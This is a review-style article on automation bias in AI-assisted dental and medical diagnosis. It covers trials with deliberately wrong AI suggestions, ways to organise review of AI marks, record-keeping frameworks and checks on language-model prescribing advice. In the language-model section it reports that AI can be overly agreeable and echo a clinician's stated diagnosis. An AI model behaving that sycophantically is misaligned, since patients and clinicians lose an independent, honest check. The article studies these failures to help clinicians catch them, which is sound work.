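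In the best-known experiment, published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system, which were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* reports that inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Moderately experienced readers were correct 24.8% of the time when the suggestion was wrong, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*. These differences combine the harm of wrong suggestions with the benefit of correct ones, so the harm compared with reading without AI would be smaller.

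### How far this applies to dentists

In two of these experiments 30% of the software's output was wrong, and in the other two nearly half was, far more than would occur in a breast screening service. Readers might rely on the software less once they noticed so many errors, or more if it were nearly always right, so the measured rates don't transfer directly to practice.

For early decay, however, 30% isn't so unrealistic. In the Cyprus test described earlier, 35% of Diagnocat's marks were wrong, and it missed 27% of the lesions. A dentist using software like that would see wrong marks about as often as Pesapane's radiologists saw altered ratings.

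A simple calculation shows when misses of this kind outweigh the benefits. Let m be the share of lesions the software misses, L the fall in the dentist's detection of those lesions, and G the rise in detection of the lesions it marks. AI support raises the total found only if

(1 − m) × G > m × L, or G > L × m ÷ (1 − m)

Suppose the software misses 27% of lesions (m) and, as in Taib's study, using it lowers the dentist's sensitivity on those lesions by 32 percentage points (L). The dentist would then have to gain about 12 points on the lesions the software marks to break even. Nobody has measured L properly for dentists. Several of the dental trials found higher overall sensitivity with AI, so their dentists must have gained more on the marked lesions than they lost on the missed ones, but the Amsterdam dentists may have lost more than they gained.

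The errors that researchers insert for a study may also differ from those the software makes itself. Software tends to miss faint lesions and mark confusing shadows, which human readers find difficult too. If a researcher alters the ratings on easy images, a reader ought to catch the errors, while real errors may be harder to spot and easier to excuse.

Disease was common in these experiments, as it was in the dental trials. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), points out that readers are more likely to miss disease when it is rarer, so a dentist whose patients have little decay may be more likely to overlook a lesion than these studies suggest.

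Evidence from real screening is more encouraging. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds, which include those the readers had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 vs. 1.76 per 1,000). Automation bias could still have caused some misses, but the benefits were evidently larger. Sánchez concludes that the studies showing harm are too small or too limited in design to establish how large or lasting the harm is.

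Dentists also often have the patient in the chair, which radiologists usually don't, so they can dry the tooth, probe the gum or test the pulp before they act on a wrong mark. That helps much less with an unmarked lesion between two teeth, because a dentist who doesn't suspect anything has no particular reason to separate them. Dentists spend only a small part of their day reading images, whereas radiologists spend most of theirs doing so.

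### Explanations, warnings and experience

If dentists could see why the software marked something, they might catch more of its errors. Pesapane's team tested this idea on radiologists using heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that most influenced the software's output. Radiologists followed the altered ratings in 17.8% of readings with heatmaps, compared with 36.1% without them, and wrongly revised their first answer in 17.2%, compared with 33.9%.

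This result may overstate how much the heatmaps helped, because the heatmap session always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same mammograms for the third time. The altered ratings may also have made the heatmaps unusually revealing. If the researchers left the heatmaps unchanged, each one reflected the software's original rating, and a careful reader could notice that it didn't fit the altered one. When software makes a real mistake, the heatmap and the rating come from the same faulty calculation and may agree.

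Other studies found less benefit from explanations. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians using systematically biased AI were 61.7% accurate without explanations and 63.9% accurate with them, not a significant difference, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Heatmaps and diagnoses both helped the radiographers in Rainey's study, except when the AI was wrong. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites research in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct.

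Dental software already outlines the area it classifies as diseased, but the outline doesn't explain why. Glick and colleagues count their coloured labels as a form of explanation, yet the students still followed the incorrect label.

Warnings alone also seem weak. Glick's students knew the software was about 80% accurate, which means one error in five teeth, but they weren't told which label to doubt. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after learning the system was unreliable. Training has a mixed record. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with AI training still followed wrong advice.

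Experience helps more clearly, at least against wrong marks and ratings. The most experienced radiologists were the least affected in the aneurysm study and in Dratsch's and Pesapane's experiments. In Pesapane's, the most experienced followed 30.0% of altered ratings and the least experienced followed 41.7%, but each group had only two readers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that, among Rosbach's pathologists, those with more experience and more belief in their own ability relied less on the AI, while those who felt more confident during the AI-assisted readings relied on it more.

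Experience seems to protect dentists less against the software's omissions than against its false marks. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still overlooked many of the cancers the software missed. In Amsterdam, the dental radiologists' sensitivity fell by as much as the general dentists'. In the root-tip trial, the most experienced dentists were the ones who found significantly less disease with AI. A senior dentist can recognise an overlap shadow and dismiss a mark on it, but that knowledge doesn't help with a lesion they never look at. A fixed order of work, or software that shows how certain it is, may prevent more of these misses than seniority does.

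### Rejecting marks that are right

A dentist can also distrust the software too much. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites research in which participants penalised a machine expert more heavily than a human one for the same error rate. The same doctor can probably trust software too much at some times and too little at others. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* found that physicians choosing cancer treatments showed both automation bias and signs of an aversion to algorithms.

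Nobody seems to have measured how often dentists reject the software's correct marks. A researcher would have to record each correct mark and whether the dentist kept it. Sensitivity with AI doesn't measure this, because a dentist might reject ten correct marks and find ten other lesions alone. In the panoramic trial, the young dentists with AI found slightly more decay than the software did, so they probably didn't reject many of its correct marks. One dentist told the ADA Health Policy Institute that the software is right only 30% of the time, and a dentist who believes that might reject far more.

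Distrusting the software helps only if the dentist mainly doubts the marks that are wrong. Diagnocat made 141 correct marks and 77 wrong ones in the Cyprus test. A dentist who responded to a general warning by rejecting every third mark, without knowing which to doubt, would remove about 26 false marks but also dismiss 47 real lesions. The 52 lesions the software hadn't marked would be as easy to overlook as before.

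## How to arrange the review of AI findings

Telling dentists to be careful does little if they don't know which marks to doubt. A practice has more control over when its dentists see the software's output and what happens when they disagree with it. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Errors it can catch | Errors it lets through | Cost in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dentist sees the marks from the start | Lesions the software marks that the dentist would have overlooked | Lesions the software missed, and wrong marks that look plausible | Probably the least |
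| The dentist reads first, then sees the marks | The same lesions, plus any that only the dentist noticed | Lesions that neither noticed, and correct findings the dentist drops after seeing the marks | Some extra time on each image |
| The AI stays hidden, and a disagreement sends the case to a second dentist | The first dentist's errors, if the AI disagrees and the second dentist is right | Errors that the dentist and the AI share | A second reading of some cases |
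| The AI abstains when it is uncertain | Wrong marks in doubtful areas | Errors the software makes confidently, and disease in the areas it leaves to the dentist | Unknown |

No dental study seems to have compared all four, so the evidence comes from separate studies, some from other branches of medicine.

### Seeing the marks from the start

The software marks its findings on the X-ray before the dentist opens it. The dentist then accepts or rejects each mark and adds anything else they notice. Dentists worked this way in ADEPT, the Envista study and the Amsterdam study. Sensitivity rose in ADEPT and the Envista study but fell in the Amsterdam study, where the software found less decay than the dentists did alone.

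This arrangement also makes supervision hard to check. If the final chart matches the software's marks, nobody can tell whether the dentist examined the unmarked surfaces or skipped them.

Reading X-rays with AI seems to be quicker. In Amsterdam, Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues found that readers finished 25 bitewings 12.3 minutes sooner with AI, or about 30 seconds per image. However, everyone used AI in the second session, so familiarity with the task may explain part of the saving, which wasn't statistically significant among general dentists alone. The researchers suggest that readers trusted the unmarked surfaces and examined them less closely. If so, they saved some of the time by not looking for lesions the software had missed. A review, *Detection of Periapical Lesions Using Artificial Intelligence*, describes a study in which novice dentists read periapical X-rays about 20% faster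 with AI.

### Reading first, then seeing the marks

In this arrangement, the dentist reads the plain image and writes down the findings, then switches on the AI's marks and reconsiders. The Berlin trial allowed dentists to work in roughly this order. Castner, Arsiwala-Scheppach and colleagues (2024), in *Expert gaze as a usability indicator of medical AI decision support systems*, found that on average dentists switched the marks on about 44% of the way through their time on an image and kept them on for about a quarter of that time, so they did most of their reading on the plain X-ray.

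Early-career dentists in the panoramic trial could also look at each X-ray unaided before switching on the AI's marks. According to *Multicentre Evaluation of AI-Assisted Caries Detection on Panoramic Radiographs Among Early-Career Dentists*, AI helped them most clearly with patients who had two or more decayed teeth. With AI, they found every decayed tooth in 59.5% of those patients, compared with 37.8% without it. But the trial didn't compare reading the X-ray first with seeing the marks first, so it can't show whether the order mattered.

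A trial in general medicine did compare the two orders. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Of these doctors, 27 saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Doctors who saw the AI's diagnoses first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards.

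The 3-point gap between the two orders may be due to chance, because the researchers had sized the trial to detect a gap of 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference.

This result doesn't support reading first, but the AI scored 87% on its own, compared with the doctors' 75%, so the doctors generally gained by following it. The Amsterdam dentists were in the opposite position. Reading first is probably most useful when the dentist is the better reader, or when nobody knows which is better.

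A dentist who writes down an answer first may still change it after seeing the software's. The radiologists in Pesapane's study changed many correct first readings after seeing an altered rating. Dentists therefore also need a rule for when to change a finding. A sensible rule is to drop a finding only for a reason visible in the image or the mouth, never just because the software left the area unmarked.

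In the Amsterdam figures, general dentists working alone found on average 109 of the 152 decayed surfaces and made 17 false marks, while the software made 2 false marks. Under such a rule, the dentists would have kept all their own findings and added every mark from the software, so they would have found at least 109 decayed surfaces and made at most 19 false marks. With AI on the screen, they found 97 and made 7 false marks. The rule would therefore have added at least 12 decayed surfaces and at most 12 false marks, some of which the dentist could have rejected after examining the tooth.

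People may also skip recording their own findings first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 doctors who were supposed to answer first didn't follow the instructions on every case, and some gave the AI the case without their own answer. Software that hides the AI's marks until the dentist has entered some findings would make this step harder to skip.

Whether the doctor or the AI answers first can affect a language model's answer as well as the doctor's. In a sample of cases where the doctor answered first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. X-ray software that analyses only the image avoids this problem.

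### Keeping the AI hidden

A practice can also run the software without showing its output to anyone. The dentist decides, the system compares that decision with the AI's, and if the two differ, a second dentist gives an opinion.

*AI-initiated second opinions* (Dascalu et al., 2024) tested this idea in a simulation. Dental students in Copenhagen looked at teeth with deep decay and predicted whether removing the decay would expose the pulp. The 290 patients had already been treated, so the researchers knew the outcomes.

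The 25 students disagreed with the AI in 1,085 of 3,624 readings, or 30%. For each disagreement, the researchers replaced the student's answer with another randomly chosen student's. The students' average F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.586 to 0.645. A majority vote among three students on every case gave only 0.608, even though it needed two extra readings per case, compared with 0.3 when only the disputed answers were replaced.

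The AI was therefore good at picking out cases that needed another opinion. It would have scored even higher deciding alone (0.71), because the second student often repeated the first one's mistake. But the AI was trained on data from patients in the same treatment trial and might do worse elsewhere.

The scheme can't catch errors that the dentist and the AI share. In 171 of the cases, more than 70% of the students agreed with the AI, but the AI was wrong in 27 of those cases (about 16%). Most students had made the same mistake, so their answers wouldn't have prompted a second opinion. The scheme also doesn't keep the AI's answer secret when there are only two options, because a dentist who predicts no exposure and then hears that the case needs a second opinion can work out that the AI predicted exposure.

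Each student reading took about 12 seconds, but getting a colleague's opinion takes much longer in practice, and a dentist who works alone may have nobody to ask. Bitewings would also produce many more disagreements, because each image shows many surfaces. In the Amsterdam study, the gap between the dentists' and the software's totals implies at least 40 disagreements over 25 bitewings, or more than six for a set of four. Those images had about six decayed surfaces each, so ordinary patients' images would produce fewer disagreements. Even so, a practice would probably have to save second opinions for disagreements that affect whether to drill.

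### Letting the AI abstain

Some AI systems can withhold their output when it is likely to be wrong and leave the case to the clinician, which researchers call selective prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients with severe breathing problems. Each clinician read written cases and decided whether the patients needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease, which can occur together.

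The clinicians first handled three cases without AI. In the next six, about half the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the AI's predictions. The rest saw a message that "the model defers to you" in place of the predictions the researchers withheld. The table covers only the withheld predictions, about 89% of which were wrong.

| What the clinician saw | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
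|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI had abstained | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the AI abstained, clinicians gave about as few unneeded treatments as they did without AI, but they missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. They may have taken an abstention to mean that the condition was absent, although they all had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Clinicians who had used such tools before were much less affected, but the study wasn't designed to test that difference.

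The study also made abstention look easier than it is, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold. Real software has to rely on its own scores, so it would still show wrong answers that it scored with high confidence. The researchers didn't report how long the decisions took.

Some dental software already abstains without notifying the dentist. Overjet's product, for instance, generally leaves heavy overlaps unmarked, so they look the same on the screen as healthy contacts. A label such as "not assessed" would be clearer, but the hospital results suggest that some dentists would treat it as "healthy". Requiring the dentist to enter a finding for each contact the software did not assess might help, though nobody seems to have tested this.

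### Reviewing one set of bitewings

For bitewings, it seems best for now that the dentist reads the image before seeing the AI's marks. This keeps the marks from influencing the dentist's own search, works with software that can switch its marks off, and doesn't need a second dentist. The table sets out a full review that follows this order. No study seems to have tested the whole routine.

| Step | Support |
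|---|---|
| Check the patient and the image quality | Manufacturers' instructions, and studies of image errors |
| Read the images without marks | Allowed in two dental trials, but not compared with seeing the marks first |
| Write down the findings | Tested by Everett and colleagues on written medical cases, without a clear advantage over seeing the AI first |
| Switch on the marks | Several randomised dental trials, with mixed results |
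| Examine each disagreement | No direct test |
| Search the unmarked areas again | Manufacturers' advice to read the plain images |
| Compare with earlier X-rays and the mouth | Ordinary clinical guidance, not tested as a check on AI |
| Decide and record the decision | Expert advice |

Suppose a patient comes for a check-up two years after their last X-rays. The dentist examines them, decides that new bitewings are justified and explains that software will also analyse the images.

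When the four bitewings appear, the dentist checks that they belong to this patient and that left and right aren't swapped. One contact overlaps heavily, but the neighbouring bitewing shows it clearly, so the dentist doesn't need to repeat the X-ray.

The dentist checks the images in the usual order with the AI's marks off, looking at each contact, the edges of the fillings and the bone level. The dentist sees a shadow in the outer dentine of the lower left first molar and another in the inner enamel of the upper right second premolar, enters both in the chart and only then switches on the marks.

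The software has marked three places: the same lower left molar, an upper left premolar and the neck of a lower right molar. It hasn't marked the upper right premolar, so there are three disagreements to resolve.

The dentist enlarges the plain image of the upper left premolar and finds a faint enamel shadow they had overlooked. It looks the same on the X-ray from two years ago, so they add it to the chart and plan to monitor it. The mark at the neck of the lower right molar follows a dark band that stops at the bone, and the tooth next to it has the same band. The root also feels hard and smooth, so the dentist concludes that the band is cervical burnout and rejects the mark.

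The finding on the upper right premolar needs more careful review, because the dentist could easily drop it now that the software's output seems to contradict it. But the shadow is plainly visible and wasn't there two years ago, so the dentist keeps the finding, recommends fluoride and arranges another bitewing in a year.

Suppose a dentist and the software agree in their reading of a lower left molar. Both are looking at the same X-ray, so they could be wrong for the same reason. A shadow on the tooth has deepened since the last X-ray, so the dentist places an elastic ring between the teeth to separate them and checks for a hole a few days later.

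Before finishing, the dentist switches the AI's marks off again and goes over the areas where neither the dentist nor the AI has found anything, in case the marks drew attention away from those areas.

### What to write in the record

Perry and colleagues recommend documenting the tool's name, version and output, how the dentist interpreted or acted on the output, and whether the dentist agreed with it. Rattan (2026) gives similar advice in *Embracing AI*, adding the reason for the final decision and confirmation that the dentist discussed the AI with the patient.

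Raj Rattan also created a two-part framework for Dental Protection, a membership organisation that supports dentists in legal disputes. According to Dental Protection's *Artificial Intelligence*, the first part, INFORMED, guides the decision while the patient is there, and the second, RECORDS, guides the notes afterwards. The edition for doctors, Medical Protection's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists every item.

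The letters of INFORMED stand for:

- Identify: choose a suitable system that complies with the rules, check that it suits the practice's patients and train the people who use it.
- Nature of output: note whether the AI detects disease, predicts risk, simulates a result, measures something or highlights an area.
- Findings: compare the output with symptoms, medical history and test results.
- Oversight: keep the final decision and explain why the output was accepted or overridden.
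- Risk: tell the patient about limitations such as false positives, and invite questions.
- Monitoring: log each use so that the practice can audit it later.
- Explainability: understand how the AI reached its output and explain it in plain language.
- Duty of care: remember that the clinician is likely to be legally and ethically responsible.

Explainability is the hardest of these to achieve. A dentist can explain that the software outlined a dark area because it resembled decay in the training images, but can rarely say why the software marked one shadow and not another.

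The table shows how RECORDS could apply to the patient above.

| Item | What it asks for | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The system's name and version, and how and when the dentist used it | Product X, version 4.2, on four bitewings today, after I had read them without marks |
| Evaluate | The purpose | Second check for decay between the teeth |
| Compare | AI output against the clinical findings | I charted lower left 6 and upper right 5. AI marked lower left 6, upper left 4 and lower right 7 |
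| Oversight | Confirmation that the clinician reviewed all relevant information | I checked the plain images, the previous bitewings and the mouth |
| Rationale | The clinical reasons | I rejected lower right 7 as burnout (root hard). I kept upper right 5 because it is new. I added upper left 4, unchanged in two years |
| Document | AI's role and limits, and the discussion with the patient | I explained that AI marks can be wrong. Patient agrees to the plan |
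| Safety | Steps to prevent foreseeable harm | Elastic ring at lower left 6, look again in a few days. Bitewing of upper right 5 in a year |

The numbers are dentists' shorthand for a tooth's position, counted back from the front of the mouth.

RECORDS has no item for what the dentist found before seeing the marks, so a dentist could look at the software's output first and still complete every item. The example therefore includes the initial findings. The practice also needs them if it wants to learn whether its dentists tend to drop correct findings or reject correct marks. Saving a copy of the marked images is sensible too, because an updated version of the software might mark the same X-rays differently.

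*Use of AI in Oral healthcare*, from the Dental Council, New Zealand's dental regulator, tells dentists to explain to patients what the AI is for and get their consent before using it. This conversation therefore belongs at the start of the review, even though the dentist writes the note at the end.

All of this is expert advice. Both editions of the framework claim that INFORMED reduces automation bias, but neither cites a test of this. Rattan (2025) acknowledges in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?* that the framework relies on a clinician checking the AI, and that fatigue, workload and commercial pressure make clinicians unreliable too. A good record can show what the dentist decided and why, but a dentist can write one after a careless review.

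### Does it fit into an appointment?

Researchers have measured reading times, but not for this full routine.

| Study | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Castner and colleagues, one bitewing | 87 seconds | 109 seconds |
| Panoramic trial, one X-ray of the whole mouth | 65 seconds | 50 seconds |

The bitewing times are medians, and the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. The panoramic times are averages from a trial that randomised the order of the sessions, so its 15-second saving is more convincing than the Amsterdam saving. But its readers had at most three years' experience, and some of the researchers worked for a company that makes dental AI.

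Times from general medicine are also inconclusive. The doctors who answered before seeing the AI took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for those who saw it first, but the difference may be due to chance. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled three studies and found that clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer with a language model, with a range of uncertainty from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower.

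The bitewing times are the closest match to the routine above, because the dentists could look at the plain image before switching on the AI's marks. At those rates, a set of four bitewings takes about 5.8 minutes without AI and 7.3 minutes with it. If the second search, the comparison with earlier X-rays and the note take another two minutes, which is a guess, the review lasts just over nine minutes. The AI adds at most three and a half of those minutes, since the dentist has to read the X-rays anyway. The measured times may be longer than in ordinary practice, because dentists may take more care in a trial.

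A nine-minute review takes about a third of a 30-minute check-up, which seems manageable, particularly as patients don't need bitewings at every visit. It would take more than half of a 15-minute appointment, so the dentist would have to finish reading the images afterwards or skip some steps. Separating teeth to look for a hole requires a second visit, however long the first one is.

If time is short, the best step to drop depends on the software. If the software finds less decay than the dentist, like the product in Amsterdam, reading the X-rays without AI may be safer than relying on its marks. If it finds more, seeing the marks from the start could still catch more disease than an unaided reading, at the risk of more false marks. A practice needs to know how its own dentists and software perform to choose well.

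## Checking written advice from language models

Written advice from a language model has no underlying image for a dentist to check it against, unlike an AI's marks on a bitewing. If a dentist describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis, the reply may mix facts from the prompt, general dental knowledge and guesses, all in the same confident prose. The model may have invented some of the facts, an error called hallucination. It may also lack a fact it needed, such as a cold test result, because nobody typed it in.

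Sánchez suggests that this makes text harder to supervise than images. A doctor can easily check a mark on a scan by looking at that spot, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The trials he reviews didn't test this hypothesis.

The wording of the question matters too. The British Dental Association warns in *Using artificial intelligence (AI) in dental practice* that AI can be overly agreeable, so if a dentist asks "This is an abscess, isn't it?", it may just say yes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, the AI repeated doctors' diagnoses far more often when the doctors had answered first. Asking a neutral question in a new conversation gives a more independent answer.

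### What the model was never told

A written record can leave out a lot. In *Large Language Models for Endodontic Symptom Assessment and Treatment Planning*, Seo, Cheong and colleagues (2026) gave the text records of 100 real patients with pulp or root-tip disease to four language models and to groups of dentists and students. None of them saw the X-rays, although some records described them. Specialists in general dentistry reached the full correct diagnosis in only 48% of cases, judged against the diagnosis of a colleague who had the complete records and images.

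The best model, ChatGPT 4.0, scored 32%, but the researchers ran the models in late 2024, so that figure is out of date. The specialists' result still suggests how much worse even experts do without the full record, though some of their errors may have been differences over terminology.

A language model's answer won't necessarily include questions about missing information. In *Guideline Concordance of Antibiotic Recommendations From Large Language Models in Dentistry*, Alkhanishvili, Gogilashvili and colleagues (2026) collected 360 answers about antibiotics, and none included a question for the dentist. The researchers wrote the cases for the test, so the cases may have contained all the necessary information. A dentist typing two lines between patients will often provide less, so the first thing to check is whether the prompt left anything out.

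### How recent models score

In September 2026, Alkhanishvili and colleagues tested the free versions of three chatbots on 20 fictional cases, in English and Georgian. Guidelines called for an antibiotic in half of the cases. A fully correct answer had to match the guidelines on whether to prescribe, on the drug, dose and duration, and on when to refer the patient.

*Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models* (Kızıltoprak, Karaca and Uslu, 2026) used the records of 105 real patients with advanced gum disease. Clinicians summarised each patient's measurements, and the models classified the disease by stage (severity, from I to IV), grade (mainly how fast it progresses) and extent. Gum specialists, who had nearly always worked from the full records, set the correct answers.

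For *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, Isleyen and Aydemir (2026) wrote 36 questions about drugs in oral surgery, including drug interactions. They scored the answers out of 15 themselves, without knowing which model had produced each one.

| Test | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gum disease, all three parts correct | 99% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 95% (3.1 Pro) | 86% (Sonnet 5) |
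| Antibiotics in English, fully correct | 19 of 20 (free version) | 19 of 20 (3.6 Flash) | 19 of 20 (Sonnet 5) |
| Antibiotics in Georgian, fully correct | 18 of 20 (free version) | 14 of 20 (3.6 Flash) | 14 of 20 (Sonnet 5) |
| Oral surgery drugs, average score out of 15 | 12.9 (5.3) | 14.2 (3.1 Pro) | 14.8 (4.6 Sonnet) |

These scores apply only to the versions tested, and companies replace their models often. The ranking also changes from test to test, so the table is a poor guide to which brand to use.

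The scores are high, but the test conditions were favourable. In the gum disease test, clinicians had already measured the pockets, read the X-rays and put the results into a standard form. Kızıltoprak and colleagues stress that the models applied rules to prepared data and did not diagnose anyone. In the oral surgery test, ChatGPT scored lower on open questions (11.8) than on multiple-choice ones (13.5), and the questions dentists have while treating patients are usually open.

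### One wrong step

The gum disease test also shows how a single mistake can make a plausible answer wrong. The classification gives priority to attachment loss, which is how far the tissue holding the tooth has come away from it. A loss of 5 mm between the teeth puts the patient in Stage III. Bone loss on the X-ray is used only when attachment loss isn't available.

Fourteen Stage III patients had attachment loss of 5 to 6 mm but bone loss below a third of the root length, which on its own would suggest Stage I or II. Claude, Gemini or both assigned these patients to the milder stages, apparently because they gave too much weight to bone loss. Under European guidelines, patients staged this way would get less intensive treatment. A dentist skimming such an answer would find the right measurements and classification system, and could easily miss that the model had applied the rules in the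 wrong order.

Asking the same question again catches some of these errors. When Claude's three attempts at a patient's stage split two to one, the majority answer was wrong in 7 of 12 cases. When all three agreed, the answer was wrong in 7 of 92. Disagreement is therefore a good reason to look more closely, but agreement doesn't confirm an answer, since all three attempts gave the same wrong stage in half of those 14 errors.

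Telling a model to act as a specialist isn't a dependable way to prevent errors either. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, tested models on guidelines for treatments that keep the tooth's pulp alive. Giving the models a professional role changed the kinds of errors they made, sometimes for the worse.

### When doctors received wrong advice

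*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports a randomised trial of what happens when trained people review incorrect advice from a language model. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan, not dentists. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically.

In a study run between June and August 2025, physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual resources and, if they wanted, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

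Physicians given unchanged advice scored 84.9%, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (uncertainty range about 8 to 20). Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with planted errors.

These averages include three cases where both groups saw the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole difference came from the other three, where the score would have fallen by about 23 points and correct first-choice diagnoses by about 29. The physicians would still have reached the right diagnosis in roughly six out of ten cases with wrong advice, which means many of them caught the error.

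The trial has no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. As Sánchez points out, it has no untrained group either. The course may have helped a little, but it didn't prevent the problem. The AI advice also had errors in half the cases, a higher rate than the newer models had in the dental tests in English. As with the radiology experiments, the effect may therefore differ in size in practice.

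Clinicians don't always take good advice either. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 92%. The doctors in Everett's trial gained more from a customised version of the same model, so the result may depend on how the tool presents its answer. In both trials the model alone scored higher than the unaided doctors, which casts doubt on the assumption that review always improves the output.

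### An antibiotic for toothache

Suppose a dentist tells a language model that a patient has had throbbing pain in a lower right molar for two days, and asks what to prescribe. The model replies that the patient has an acute abscess. It recommends co-amoxiclav three times a day for seven days and cites the Scottish Dental Clinical Effectiveness Programme (SDCEP), which publishes prescribing guidance for dentists.

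This reply is fictional, and current models may well do better. In the test by Alkhanishvili and colleagues, no answer recommended starting an antibiotic in any of the ten cases that didn't need one.

The dentist first checks the diagnosis of "abscess", because the rest of the advice depends on it and nothing in the prompt established it. The patient has no swelling or fever. Pain from a cold test lingers long after the dentist removes the cold, so the pulp is still alive but probably too inflamed to recover.

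An antibiotic doesn't cure an inflamed pulp; the dentist needs to remove the pulp or the tooth. The ADA recommends against antibiotics for most pulp and root-tip conditions, and SDCEP reserves them for infections that are spreading, make the patient ill or persist after dental treatment. The dentist can therefore reject the model's recommendation of an antibiotic without checking the dose.

A less obvious version of the same mistake is the back-up prescription, which the patient fills only if symptoms get worse. Alkhanishvili and colleagues scored 60 answers for cases needing no antibiotic, and 48 of them offered a back-up prescription. They counted those answers as correct because they didn't advise starting the drug that day. If they had counted back-up prescriptions as wrong, only 12 answers would have passed. A dentist should decide separately whether a back-up prescription is justified,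 since a patient in pain may take the tablets instead of coming back for treatment.

Now suppose the patient does have a fever and a swelling that is spreading along the jaw. An antibiotic is justified, along with treatment of the tooth, and the rest of the recommendation needs checking. (If the swelling threatens the patient's breathing, the dentist sends them to hospital immediately.)

**Allergy.** Co-amoxiclav contains a penicillin, and the prompt didn't mention allergies. The dentist asks the patient, including what happened during any past reaction.

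**Interactions.** The dentist uses a current drug reference to check whether the drug interacts with anything else the patient takes. If the antibiotic changes, the dentist repeats the check. Metronidazole, for example, is an option for some patients with a penicillin allergy, but it can strengthen the effect of the blood thinner warfarin.

**Drug, dose and duration.** For a spreading infection, the answer key based on SDCEP's guidance accepted amoxicillin 500 mg three times a day or phenoxymethylpenicillin 500 mg four times a day, for three to five days. Co-amoxiclav acts on more kinds of bacteria than this patient needs, which encourages resistance, and seven days is too long. The real models made similar mistakes in Georgian, putting co-amoxiclav first in eight of the 30 answers for patients who needed an antibiotic.

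Dentists need to check a child's dose by calculating it from the child's weight. The test included a child of 14 kg, for whom the correct range was 250 to 420 mg of amoxicillin three times a day (the upper limit is 30 mg per kg). One answer in English gave 225 mg, which looks reasonable but is below that range.

Finally, the dentist looks for the regimen in the SDCEP guidance. The guidance may not say what the model claims, an update may have replaced the passage, or another country's rules may apply. Only 28 of the 60 English answers cited any source, so the dentist often has to find the guideline without help. Even specialists need to take care with this step. Alkhanishvili's team extended the accepted duration for two of its own cases from three days to three to five days, then changed it back after rereading the source.

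### Notes written by AI

Some dentists use language models to draft their notes. These tools, often called AI scribes, transcribe a recording of the appointment and condense the transcript into a note for the dentist to approve. Errors can occur in both steps.

In *For the record*, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) searched for studies published up to the end of 2025 and found none that had tested AI-written clinical notes in dentistry. They found one test of ten speech recognition systems on dictated orthodontic records. One system changed an instruction to wear a facemask (a brace worn outside the mouth) for at least 16 hours a day into an instruction to wear it for at least ten minutes.

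Speech recognition is particularly weak on short answers, and often drops or mishears "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which can mean yes and no. Suppose a dentist asks whether the pain wakes the patient at night, and the patient, with a mirror in their mouth, says "mm-hm". If the transcript omits the reply, the note may mention only pain with cold drinks. A colleague who reads it next week could place a filling, expecting the pulp to recover, even though the night pain suggested that the tooth needed root canal treatment.

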